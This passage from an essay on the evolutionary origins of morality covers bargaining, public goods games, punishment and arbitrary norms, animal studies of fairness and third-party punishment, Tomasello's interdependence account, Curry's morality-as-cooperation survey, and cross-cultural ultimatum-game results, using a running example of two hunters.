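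If Lena had no other way to get food, her fallback would be 0 and the solution would give her only 4 portions to Piet's 8. The hungrier she would be without him, the less she gets. Many people would call this taking advantage of her. The game theorist Ken Binmore, who has his own bargaining theory of fairness, accepts that fairness norms reflect "the historical accidents frozen into the power structure" of a society. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked participants about two scenarios with "rational" outcomes of the kind Nash's theory recommends. In one scenario, more than 80 per cent judged the outcome immoral, and in the other that was the most common answer. This is evidence against the theory as a description of how people make moral judgements, at least in those two cases. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* raises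 a related objection. If a community thinks it honest for a high-born hunter to give a low-born partner a third of the game, a hunter who gives more earns no extra credit, and the custom can last in some market conditions.

Partner choice may also explain why people care about fairness when nobody is watching. Baumard and colleagues imagine two partners with equally good records. Bob treats others well because it is in his interest, and Ann does so because she thinks it is right. Ann is the safer choice, since Bob will cheat as soon as he believes he can get away with it. Bob can try to hide his reasons, but people read motives quite well, and he may lose the whole community's trust after one mistake. Selection could therefore favour people who really are like Ann. Her kind of concern can spread because it benefits those who have it, but the benefit is not their motive, so the theory does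 not reduce moral feeling to the self-interest that Darwin ruled out.

### Punishment and who pays for it

Partner choice works less well when many people share one resource. Lena can refuse to hunt with Piet, but when the whole valley repairs a dam, she cannot stop his field from benefiting even if he didn't help.

Economists study this with the public goods game. Four players receive 10 units each and may put them into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including those who put nothing in. If everyone contributes, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each player gets 20. If Piet alone keeps his 10, the other three put in 30, which becomes 60, and everyone receives 15. Piet ends with 25 and the others with 15. Withholding gains him 5 whatever the others do, because he gets back only 5 of every 10 he contributes. If everyone reasons as he does, they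 all end with 10 instead of 20.

Real players start out generous, but Richerson and his co-authors report that in repeated games of this sort the first defections lead to more defections, until contributions approach zero. When players can punish those who hold back, contributions stabilise, even among people who play together only once.

Any fine above 5 is enough to make contributing better for Piet, whatever the others do. With a fine of 6, he gets 19 for withholding and 20 for contributing if everyone else contributes, and 4 for withholding and 5 for contributing if nobody else does.

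But somebody has to impose the fine. Suppose it costs Lena 2 to do it, because Piet is strong and bad-tempered. When Piet withholds, she ends the round with 13, while the other two contributors, who leave the punishing to her, keep 15. If Piet contributes in the next round, all three gain 5, which more than repays Lena, but the other two paid nothing. In a group of forty, one more contributor would bring Lena only half a unit per round, so punishing someone who withholds would hardly seem worth the trouble. Punishment therefore has a free-rider problem of its own. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good, which contributors who do not punish can exploit.

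Punishers may recover their losses in several ways. The review *Punishment* mentions that onlookers may treat a punisher better afterwards. The *Scientific American* article *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members signal that they are willing to punish and then do it together, so that they share the loss. People in laboratory experiments also pay to punish when nobody is watching and they will never meet the offender again. Some researchers think that this impulse evolved in small groups where such situations were rare.

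A norm can also require people to punish. Lena's neighbours lost no meat when Piet left, yet they may be angry on her behalf and think less of anyone who still hunts with him. In *The Evolution of Norms*, Bendor and Swistak argue that norms that lead people to punish wrongs done to others are necessary to stabilise behaviour in a large class of games.

### "Or anything else"

Suppose the valley requires everyone to wear a heavy ceremonial hat in summer. The hat benefits nobody, wearing it causes discomfort equal to a loss of 5, and the fine for going without is 6. Each person does better to wear the hat, so everyone wears it and is 5 worse off than without the rule. The fine works as it did for the common pot, since in both cases it only has to exceed what a person saves by disobeying.

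The rule could just as well be cruel. People in the valley might fine anyone who gives food to a widow or fails to fight a duel when insulted. If neighbours also punish those who refuse to punish, even people who privately hate the rule have a reason to enforce it.

The title of Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, states this result. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, they had two models. In one, punishing free riders kept up a substantial amount of cooperation. In the other, punishers also punished cooperators who did not punish, and it was this model that allowed punishment to stabilise any behaviour. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions whether real people punish non-punishers in this way, and argues that punishment can recruit cooperation without it. If this criticism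 is right, the range of possible norms may be narrower than Boyd and Richerson's title suggests, although a norm about wearing a hat would still need only a fine that somebody is willing to impose.

*Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that punishment and reputation can sustain. Punishers do not always target free riders. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* discusses a comparison of cities, published by Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues in 2008, in which players in some places paid to punish people whose contributions had benefited them. In the model in *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as useful ones, because a norm's success depends on what it costs its followers and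 not on what it does for the group.

Competition between groups may weed out some of the bad rules. A valley without the hat rule gets ten units a head instead of five, so it may grow faster, attract more newcomers or be copied by its neighbours. Darwin made the same argument about tribes, but with inherited virtues in place of norms. For the inherited version, Nowak's rule for selection between groups is that helping can spread if *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the largest size a group can reach before it splits and *m* is the number of groups. If *b*/*c* is 3, ten groups of up to ten people are enough, since 1 + 10/10 is 2, but four such groups are too few, since 1 + 10/4 is 3.5.

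The rule holds only if people rarely change groups, because migration soon makes groups genetically alike. Differences in norms may survive migration better, since newcomers adopt local norms to avoid punishment. Richerson and colleagues therefore put most weight on selection between groups with different cultures, and *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* argues that such competition is necessary for useful norms to prevail over others. This competition need not involve war, but it favours whatever helps a group grow or spread, and raiding neighbours may do that as effectively as repairing a dam.

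### Stable behaviour and right behaviour

None of these calculations assumes free will. Each hunter in the simulation by Debove and colleagues consists of eight inherited numbers and a level of productivity. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* uses the five mechanisms Nowak describes, including relatedness, repeated encounters and reputation, to explain how tumour cells might cooperate. A fine alters what people do by changing what happens if they disobey, which is how d'Holbach thought laws work. Both determinists and libertarians can accept all of this, because the models do not show that determinism is true.

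The models show how human norms could have arisen under certain assumptions, but not how they actually arose. Several reach the same result by different routes. Debove and colleagues note that theory alone cannot settle whether the sense of fairness evolved biologically or spread by learning, since the same equations can describe either process.

Stability does not justify a norm either. A norm is stable if nobody gains by breaking it alone, and that is true of both the common pot rule and the hat rule. The pot rule leaves everyone with 20 instead of 10, while the hat rule leaves everyone with 5 instead of 10. Anyone who thinks it bad for people to be worse off for no reason can use those figures to condemn the hat rule, but that judgement is a premise they add to the figures. In most of these models the units also measure offspring rather than welfare, so a rule could raise the number of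 children in the valley while making their parents miserable.

The same gap affects claims about desert. In the simulation, the stronger producer ends up with two thirds of the food because others want to work with them. People often feel that the better worker deserves the larger share, but the program assigns productivity at random at birth, so the strong producers did nothing to become strong.

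## Expectations and obligations in other social animals

The simulated hunters in these models feel nothing, whereas Lena minds that Piet left his post and, if Darwin's theory of conscience is right, Piet will come to mind it too. Studies of other social animals can help to show which of these feelings depend on human intelligence and language. Their findings depend heavily on the test used, however, because a monkey that shares its food may feel that it ought to or may simply want to, and it can't tell us which.

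### Parents, offspring and friends

Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026), in *Social interdependencies*, propose definitions of minimal morality and minimal normativity that an animal without language could meet. An animal has minimal morality if it feels a motive to help that is something like a sense of obligation. It has minimal normativity if it expects a partner to behave in a certain way and reacts badly when the partner does not. Piet had minimal morality if he felt any pull to stay at his post, and Lena has minimal normativity.

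Van Schaik and colleagues think that expectations and obligations both began with parental care. A bird with chicks has to leave the nest, find food and bring it back uneaten, so its motive to feed them must last while it can't see or hear them. Separating parents from their young distresses both and raises their levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Parents and offspring also disagree about how much care the parents should give and for how long, and young animals may throw tantrums at weaning. Van Schaik and colleagues take this as a sign that each side has expectations of the other.

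Some of their evidence comes from experiments with marmosets, small monkeys whose group members help parents to raise the young. Adults shared food when it was in a puzzle that the young could not solve, often without waiting for them to beg, but stopped sharing the same food when it was easy to get. Once the young reach a certain age, adults refuse them even if they keep begging. The adults are therefore responding to need and age as well as to begging. But they would behave the same way if they simply wanted to feed helpless youngsters, and a young marmoset can want food without thinking that anyone owes it some.

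This difficulty affects the whole proposal. Van Schaik and colleagues say that what people call an obligation appears in animal behaviour as a motivation, but Piet's desire for the hare was a motivation too. To call one of his motives an obligation and the other an appetite, we need some further difference between them. Distress at being kept from helping might be that difference, although a hungry animal kept from its food is also distressed.

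On this account, evolution then reused the mechanisms of parental care for bonds between adults, probably first between relatives and later between mates and unrelated friends. Bonded animals depend on each other, but each can still gain a little by doing less than its share, so bonds need both a motive to help and a way to monitor the partner. Hormonal evidence supports the link with parental care. Oxytocin, a hormone that helps regulate the care of young, rises in wild chimpanzees after they groom a bonded partner but not after they groom another group member.

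In many primate species, an animal is more likely to help another that has just groomed it. Using data from an earlier review of reciprocity studies, Van Schaik and colleagues found that animals returned help in about 73 per cent of the studies that involved grooming, against 38 per cent of those in which they exchanged tokens. Since both kinds of study test whether animals return help, the researchers suggest that touch triggers the motive to repay. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). If grooming made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in six. The grooming studies were also mainly observations of animals living in their groups, while the token studies were experiments with food. Animals that groom each other a lot spend more time together and so have more chances to help.

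### Unequal pay

Animals usually leave a bad partner, as the reef fish do when a cleaner cheats them, so researchers seldom see one animal hold another to its expectations. The best-known evidence comes from how captive monkeys treat human experimenters.

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment in which two capuchin monkeys in neighbouring cages each handed a token to an experimenter in return for food. When both received cucumber, they generally continued to exchange. When one received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other often kept its token or refused the cucumber, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that the monkeys objected to unequal rewards. They had tested only five animals, all female.

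Seeing a grape may also make a monkey disappointed with cucumber, whoever gets the grape. To test this, many later studies added a condition in which the experimenter put the grape in an empty cage, or held it up and then gave both animals cucumber. If monkeys compare their own food with a neighbour's, they should refuse cucumber more often when the neighbour actually gets the grape.

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combines the original data from 23 such studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Animals refused their food more often when the experimenter had shown them something better, but it made almost no difference whether a neighbour then received it. The result was the same when the analysis included only species that earlier studies had reported to dislike inequality. Humans in equivalent experiments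 object to a neighbour's better treatment, beyond their disappointment at missing the better reward.

This is strong evidence against the original reading of the capuchin experiment, but it covers only tasks in which an animal accepts or refuses a reward. Ritov and colleagues left out experiments on cooperation, where fairness might matter more, and studies of dogs, which often find a dislike of inequality but measure it differently. Bonobos may be an exception. In both experiments in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (2025), bonobos refused more often when they got the worse food, and disappointment with the experimenter did not explain this. But the results of the second experiment only partly fitted a dislike of inequality.

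The animals could be disappointed with the food or with the person. Van Schaik and colleagues favour the second explanation, that the animals treat the experimenter as a bonded partner who is giving them less than he could. They mention that primates sometimes threaten an experimenter after failing a test and getting no reward. These threats may not support that explanation, since people also get angry with vending machines. Ritov and colleagues could not tell the two explanations apart, because only two of their studies compared a human with a machine that dispensed food.

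*Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, by Jensen, Call and Tomasello, gives better evidence that some animals care about how others treat them. The chimpanzees in the study could knock away another chimpanzee's food, and they did so when the other had stolen the food from them, but not when they were merely worse off. Lena makes much the same distinction, since she would not be angry with Piet for having a hare if a storm had scattered the deer.

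### Harm to others

Many researchers treat anger on another's behalf, like that of Lena's neighbours, as the best test for a norm, because an animal that retaliates for its own loss may only be defending its interests.

*No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (Riedl, Jensen and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which dominant chimpanzees could punish a thief. They retaliated when the thief took their own food but did nothing when it took another chimpanzee's food, even when the victim was a relative.

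The strongest evidence on the other side concerns infants. In the wild, when a male attacks an infant in his own group, most of the others scream and bark, and some take risks to defend the mother and her young. To test how chimpanzees react when they have nothing to gain or lose, Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015, *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*) showed videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees to 17 animals in two Swiss zoos. One video showed attacks on infants, including killings, and the others showed nut cracking, fights between adults, and a hunt in which chimpanzees killed a monkey about the size of an infant.

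The chimpanzees watched the infanticide video about four times as long as any other, according to The New Daily (2015). Other videos also included screaming, and the hunting video also showed a small animal being killed, so neither screaming nor killing explains the difference. The researchers had also predicted that the chimpanzees would show more signs of distress (scratching, yawning and pacing), but in general they did not. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may notice a violation among strangers but react emotionally only when their own group is involved.

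Primates look longer at things they do not expect, so the result is consistent with the chimpanzees expecting adults not to kill infants. But that expectation is different from thinking that adults *should* not kill infants. A person may stare at a man walking down the street on stilts without disapproving of him. Two of the 17 chimpanzees had killed infants.

Chimpanzees also break up fights. In *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012) counted how often bystanders in four zoo groups intervened without attacking either side. In one group, where three new females had just arrived and two males were competing for the top rank, the two leading males intervened in 69 of 438 conflicts, or about 16 per cent. The figure was 6 per cent or less in the other groups, and no bystander intervened in any of the 256 conflicts recorded during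 a calm period at Chester Zoo. This pattern suggests that the peacemakers wanted to keep the group stable, but they also benefit from peace themselves because they live in the group. Since they do not take sides, their behaviour gives no sign that they think one of the fighters did wrong.

Van Schaik and colleagues find little evidence that primates impose norms on one another. They know of no report of bystanders reacting when a female abuses an infant, or when an animal fails to help a friend who has recently groomed it. Even the outcry over infanticide may come from many individuals who each fear for their own young. Intervening is also risky, so bystanders face the same free-rider problem as people who punish.

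### Looking for norms without reading minds

Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *In search of animal normativity*, think that researchers should look for norms in animals' behaviour before asking what psychology produces them. Sceptics say that animals lack the psychology that norms require, but researchers disagree about what that psychology is, even in humans. Some think it includes beliefs about what other people think one ought to do, while others think that ordinary learning from reward and punishment is enough. Research on animal culture stalled in a similar way in the 1990s over whether animals could really imitate. It moved on when researchers began by identifying traditions in behaviour and only later asked what produced them.

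Westra and his co-authors suggest looking first for a "normative regularity", a pattern of behaviour that the members of a community maintain by penalising deviation or rewarding conformity. Everyone drinking a lot of water on a hot day is a pattern but not a norm, because thirst explains it. The rewards and penalties can be mild, such as grooming a conformist more or avoiding a deviant.

Several well-known cases lack the evidence that the test requires. Researchers taught neighbouring groups of vervet monkeys to prefer either blue or pink maize. Monkeys that moved to a group with the other preference switched colours, although both kinds were available. This could be a norm, or the newcomers could have assumed that the locals knew which food was good. To find out, researchers would have to observe how the locals treat a newcomer who does not switch. In a zoo group of chimpanzees where the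 females walked with their arms crossed, one of two new females took up the habit and later seemed better integrated than the other. This is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from only two animals, and a more sociable chimpanzee might be quicker both to copy others and to make friends.

Swarming Mormon crickets march together and eat any that fall out of line, so under this definition their marching counts as a normative regularity. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) accept this odd consequence in *Human and nonhuman norms*. They would rather start with a broad category and then ask how its members differ, for example in whether individuals represent a rule or can state it in words. They describe the current evidence for animal norms as only suggestive. Even a clear case would not show that an animal thinks anything is wrong, since crickets can eat a straggler without having a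 standard of conduct. Eating stragglers can maintain a pattern that has nothing else to recommend it, as the fine for not wearing a hat can.

### Whether any of this is morality

De Waal, a leading advocate of continuity between apes and humans, argued that primates feel empathy. He pointed to chimpanzees that hug the loser of a fight, and to Jakie, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who watched his aunt struggle to remove a tyre full of water from a climbing frame, then took it down and set it upright in front of her. But in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), he says he is "reluctant to call a chimpanzee a 'moral being'", because he thinks feelings alone are not enough. He found little evidence that other animals judge behaviour that does not affect them, and the experiment by Riedl and colleagues supports this.

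The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks the difference is one of kind. In her view, to be moral is to act on judgements about what one ought to do, and only a creature that can step back from its motives and ask whether it should act on them can make such judgements. However kind Jakie was, he did not ask himself whether he had a duty to help. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks the difference lies in joint commitment. When two people hunt together, each can think of the hunt as something *we* are doing, and so come to feel that each owes it to the other to do a proper share. On this view, Lena's complaint depends on a kind of agreement that only humans make. Some researchers reply that chimpanzees, bonobos and dogs also try to bring a partner back when it drops out of a shared activity. The animals may think of the activity as shared, or they may only want it to continue.

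Korsgaard's condition seems to exclude young children, and perhaps many things that adults do. Darwin's rescuer, for example, jumps into the river without stopping to ask whether he should. Critics add that Korsgaard may be conflating two questions, since reflection might give moral demands their authority, or be how people find out which demands are correct, without being necessary for having moral feelings.

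Mark Rowlands goes further and argues that an animal can act for a moral reason without knowing that it is one. In one experiment, rats opened a door to let a distressed companion out of a pool of water, and tended to do this before taking food. Rowlands thinks that if another's suffering reliably distresses a rat and this distress moves it to help, the badness of that suffering is the rat's reason. A sceptic can say that the rat only wants its own discomfort to stop. Wrage (2022), in *Caring animals and care ethics*, reaches a conclusion similar to Rowlands's from care ethics, which centres morality on meeting the needs of particular others. She argues that many animal parents already do this and need not examine their reasons for it.

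The two sides disagree mainly about which part of human morality counts as morality, and less about what animals do. *Questioning origins* warns that claims to have found the "true origin" of morality often contain an unstated view about what morality ought to be. Helping, holding partners to expectations, punishing on another's behalf and reflecting on one's duties are separate abilities, and the evidence for them in animals weakens in roughly that order.

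### Animals and free will

Researchers explain the marmosets' sharing by the age and needs of the young, and the chimpanzees' revenge by the theft that provoked it, without supposing that either animal has libertarian free will. If animals can help, expect help in return and retaliate without such freedom, then we do not need it to explain why Piet felt some pull to stay or why Lena is angry. This does not show that humans lack libertarian free will.

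A libertarian might grant this and say that free will begins with the ability Korsgaard describes, to step back and decide which motive to act on. An argument Rowlands makes against the claim that animals cannot act morally also counts against this reply. Suppose Piet can control his appetite only by examining it. His examination is another mental event, and we can ask what controls that. If nothing has to, it is unclear why the appetite needed examining, and if something does, the same question arises about that. So adding thoughts about motives does not by itself add the missing kind of control.

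Blaming animals is harder to justify than attributing motives to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wild chimpanzee named Duane who tried to lead a female, Lola, away from the group. When she didn't do what he wanted, he beat her and threw her from a tree, and she died. Rowlands would say that Duane had bad motives but is not to blame. Other philosophers draw on P. F. Strawson, who argued that resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference others show us. They think Duane may be a proper target of resentment because he was indifferent to what happened to Lola, even if humans have no standing to punish him.

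Few people now would say that Duane deserves blame in the basic desert sense. Someone who says that Piet does has to name something that Piet has and Duane lacks. It can't be just self-control or foresight, because chimpanzees can restrain their impulses and foresee many of the consequences of what they do. Libertarian free will is one candidate. Another, which a compatibilist would prefer, is that Piet could understand Lena's reasons for relying on him.

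## How human moral norms may have arisen from interdependence

Tomasello (2018), in *Précis of a natural history of human morality*, argues that our ancestors began to understand why others relied on them when they came to need one another for food. In his account, partners who could not eat without each other first came to treat each other as equally deserving, and much later, larger groups came to hold all their members to shared norms.

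### Partners who need each other

Tomasello takes chimpanzees and bonobos as the best available models of the ancestor we share with them. They have friends and allies, but each finds food mostly for itself. Male chimpanzees sometimes surround a monkey and catch it. Tomasello thinks each is only blocking the escape route that gives him the best chance of making the catch, though the hunt looks like teamwork. The others get some meat mainly because the captor can't fight them all off.

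The first members of our genus, *Homo*, appeared about two million years ago. When the climate became cooler and drier, baboons and other ground-living monkeys took much of their food. By about 400,000 years ago, Tomasello thinks, some humans got most of their food by working together and could no longer survive by foraging alone, as Piet in the stag hunt can by catching hares. Anyone who could not follow a joint plan, or who grabbed all the meat, found no partners and went hungry. Partner choice therefore favoured people who were good at cooperating and wanted to. It also favoured sympathy, because a hunter needs his partner to be fit for the next hunt.

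Tomasello derives fairness from the way a joint hunt works. One person drives the deer and another blocks the end of the valley, but they could swap places. Over many hunts, partners learn what each role requires, whoever fills it. Since the hunt needs both roles and either person could fill either one, they come to see each other as equally deserving of the meat, and anyone who took no part as undeserving of it.

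Partners could reduce the risk of choosing a bad partner by pledging to do their parts. Tomasello thinks such a pledge also implied that anyone who broke it would deserve censure. When Lena rebukes Piet, he can therefore join her in condemning what he did, and he feels guilt when he condemns it on his own. In Darwin's theory Piet feels remorse because his affection for Lena outlasts his hunger, whereas in Tomasello's he feels guilty because he judges himself by a standard he and Lena shared.

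The move to equal deserving is hard to accept as it stands. Piet can know that he needs Lena, and that she could do his job, and still want eight of the 12 portions. If she could easily find another partner, he would have a prudential reason not to take them, but not a moral one. In the bargaining models, partner choice leads to equal shares only between people whose alternatives are equally good. *Naturalizing Tomasello's history of morality* (2018) similarly questions whether Tomasello's account explains why early humans would have begun to think in terms of respect, desert and commitment. Tomasello could reply that people who really saw their partners as equals would be more reliable than people who were calculating. That would explain why the attitude spread once some people had it, but not how collaboration first produced it.

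The desert in this account need not be basic desert, since a free will sceptic could accept both the shares and the rebukes because of their good effects.

### From partners to groups

Tomasello dates the second step to around 150,000 years ago, when groups were growing, splitting and competing with one another. People now belonged to tribes that included strangers, and they needed to know which strangers they could trust. Someone who talked, cooked and dressed as they did probably shared their skills and values. To survive, people had to copy the local way of doing things and teach it to their children.

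Members began to see the whole group as one large collaboration. Some of its norms only marked who belonged. Others concerned sympathy and fairness, which people had cared about since they hunted in pairs, and these became moral norms. Each generation was born into norms it had not made and took them to be simply what was right and wrong. The norms also determined which excuses people would accept. If Piet tells his neighbours that he left his post in a deer hunt because he heard a child screaming, they may accept this, because they also think a child's life matters more than a deer, but they will not accept that he left because he saw a hare.

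According to a BSPS review of *A Natural History of Human Morality*, the 2016 book that Tomasello's article summarises, he wants to explain how humans came to respond to moral reasons, not to debunk morality. He uses "objective", in quotation marks, to describe how norms look to people who grew up with them. Looking objective does not make the norms stance-independent, since a child born in the valley with the hat rule would also learn that going without a hat is wrong.

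Tomasello adds that evolution does not determine anyone's moral decisions and that "we make those decisions ourselves". A determinist can agree, because upbringing, circumstances and a person's own thinking also cause decisions, and a decision that has causes is still that person's decision.

### What young children do

Much of Tomasello's evidence comes from experiments that he and his colleagues ran with young children. He makes little use of fossils, which cannot show whether a hunter felt he owed his partner anything.

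Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues (2009), in *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments*, put children in a position rather like Piet's. The experimenters tempted 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds away while they were playing with an adult. The children acknowledged that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing her the toy, more often when they had agreed to play together than when they had not. In another experiment, the adult stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds tried to bring her back, or waited for her, more often if she had agreed to play with them than if she had simply joined in. The 24 two-year-olds made no such distinction.

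In *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011) tested whether working together leads to equal sharing. Two children got four rewards by pulling them in together, by each pulling separately, or by simply finding them. One child always ended up with three and the other with one, so the child with three could make things equal by giving one away. Three-year-olds did this much more often after pulling together than after pulling separately or finding the rewards. Chimpanzees let a partner have food just as often whether or not the two had worked together for it.

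The comparison with working side by side shows that effort alone does not explain the sharing. But the result does not show that the lucky child thought her partner *deserved* another reward, because children who have just done something together may like each other better or feel more generous. The experiments on marmosets had the same weakness, although three-year-olds can sometimes tell us what they think.

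Children as young as two object when somebody breaks the rules of a game. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then joined in and made a mistake. The children protested, criticised the puppet or tried to teach it the right way more often than when it did the same thing outside the game. The three-year-olds objected more explicitly than the two-year-olds. The mistake did not harm the children, but they still objected, unlike the chimpanzees that did nothing when a thief took another chimpanzee's food.

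The rule the children defended was only a few minutes old and had no purpose beyond the game. This fits Tomasello's second step well, since it suggests that children readily treat whatever they learn as the right way to do things, and that they would defend the hat rule. However, in *Young children enforce social norms selectively*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that three-year-olds objected to harmful acts by members of their own group and by outsiders alike, but objected to mistakes in a game only when a member of their own group made them.

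By the age of three, children have also had years of adults telling them to share. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) compared 866 pairs of children aged four to 15. One child in each pair could accept or reject a division of sweets, and if they rejected it, neither child got any. In all seven countries, children came to reject divisions that gave them less than their partner. In Canada, Uganda and the United States, but not in the other four countries, older children also rejected divisions that gave them more. The children had not worked together to get the sweets, so the result does not contradict the finding about collaboration. But it suggests that whether people will give up an advantage to be fair depends a good deal on where they grow up.

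### Seven kinds of cooperation

Tomasello traces morality mostly to one kind of cooperation, joint work for a shared return. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks there are several kinds, each giving rise to its own part of morality. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) defines morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in social life. It takes seven such solutions from evolutionary biology and game theory: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting possession.

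Bravery and deference belong on the list because they can settle disputes without a fight. Two men who want the same waterhole may both be badly hurt if they fight over it, but neither is hurt if they can show how strong they are and the weaker one gives way. Curry's team therefore expect people to admire both the man who stands his ground and the man who shows respect to his betters. Respect for possession prevents fights without any display of strength, because everyone lets the first to arrive keep the waterhole.

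Curry and his co-authors predicted that every society would regard all seven kinds of conduct as morally good. They searched the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of writings by anthropologists, for passages about ethics and norms in 60 societies chosen to represent the world's regions. Two of them read 3,460 paragraphs and noted where a passage treated one of the seven as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant, and the three settled their disagreements by discussion. This left 962 judgements, and in 961 the conduct counted as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone.

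In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the survey to 256 societies. They listed words for each kind of conduct, such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity, and counted how often these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

| Conduct | 60 societies, read by people | The same 60, read by computer | All 256, read by computer |
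|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Helping the group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocating | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Being brave | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respecting superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Dividing fairly | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Respecting property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The computer flagged 579 paragraphs from the original 60 societies as about family values, but the human readers agreed on only 110 of them. The family list includes words like "clan" and "nanna", which can easily occur in passages that aren't about morality. The bravery figures also differ because the computer's list covered generosity as well. Alfano and colleagues argue that the method overestimates by about the same amount everywhere, so the true figures for the other 196 societies are probably close to those for the first 60. This is reasonable, but it makes the larger survey more a rough check on the smaller one than independent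 evidence.

The smaller survey has problems too. The readers counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which makes a score of 961 out of 962 less surprising. The archive's definition of its "Ethics" heading gives loyalty, courage and respect for parents as examples, so passages filed there were likely to mention them. *Gods are watching and so what?* adds that studies of coded ethnographies in general suffer from missing information and unrepresentative samples. Still, the readers looked for societies that condemned any of the seven and found none.

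Spot checks in the larger survey turned up some awkward cases. One anthropologist wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. Bedouin who stole their enemies' cattle and Pashtun children both took pride in successful theft. Alfano and colleagues treat such cases mainly as competition between values, with courage outweighing property. Curry's theory allows for this, since on that theory people condemn one form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of a greater one. But if any apparent exception can count as a conflict between two of the seven values, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

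Critics replied to Curry and colleagues in the same issue of the journal. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that showing that people moralise cooperation does not show that they moralise nothing else. People everywhere care about what happens to corpses and about other people's sex lives, and it is hard to see how a man who has sex with a pig is a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mentioned the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents deals that would benefit both sides. They also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other preferred an equal split as fairer. Two people can therefore both value fairness and still disagree about how to divide what they earn together.

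Curry's team answered that people moralise disgust only where it helps with a problem of cooperation, as when a corpse might spread disease. They concede that they cannot fully explain sexual morality. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticises the theory for neglecting disgust.

Later tests have used a questionnaire that asks people how relevant each kind of conduct is to right and wrong, and whether they agree with certain moral statements. According to *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey*, the relevance answers in the original study fell into the seven expected groups, but the answers to the moral statements did not fit well. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* (Nejat and Hazrati, 2025) found that answers to relevance questions about the same kind of conduct agreed well with one another. In a sample of 693 Italians,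 both halves of the questionnaire fitted the seven groups. These results support the division into seven, but the questionnaire is unlikely to reveal other kinds of moral conduct because it asks only about those seven.

### How much fairness varies

People who share values can still behave very differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. University students usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and they often reject offers below 20 per cent.

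Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran such games in 15 small-scale societies (*In Search of Homo Economicus*, 2001). People in none of these societies behaved as the selfish calculation predicts, but average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever rejected an offer, however low. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver.

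Much of the difference between the societies was associated with how much people depended on cooperation outside the family and how much they bought and sold in markets. Individual differences in age, sex or wealth explained little. Machiguenga families largely support themselves, while whalers in Lamalera have to work together. We would expect this pattern if interdependence produces norms of fairness. But 15 societies is a small sample, and their histories differ in many other ways. Players may also have treated the unfamiliar game like a familiar situation, such as sharing a catch. If so, the game measured local rules more than a general preference for fairness.

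*Homo cooperans* (2026) reports an experiment in which 101,123 people in 125 countries played a two-player cooperation game for real rewards. About two thirds chose to cooperate. Participants' choices depended on what they expected of others, what they thought people ought to do and their own preferences, but the weight of each factor differed from country to country.

### Why moral demands seem to come from outside

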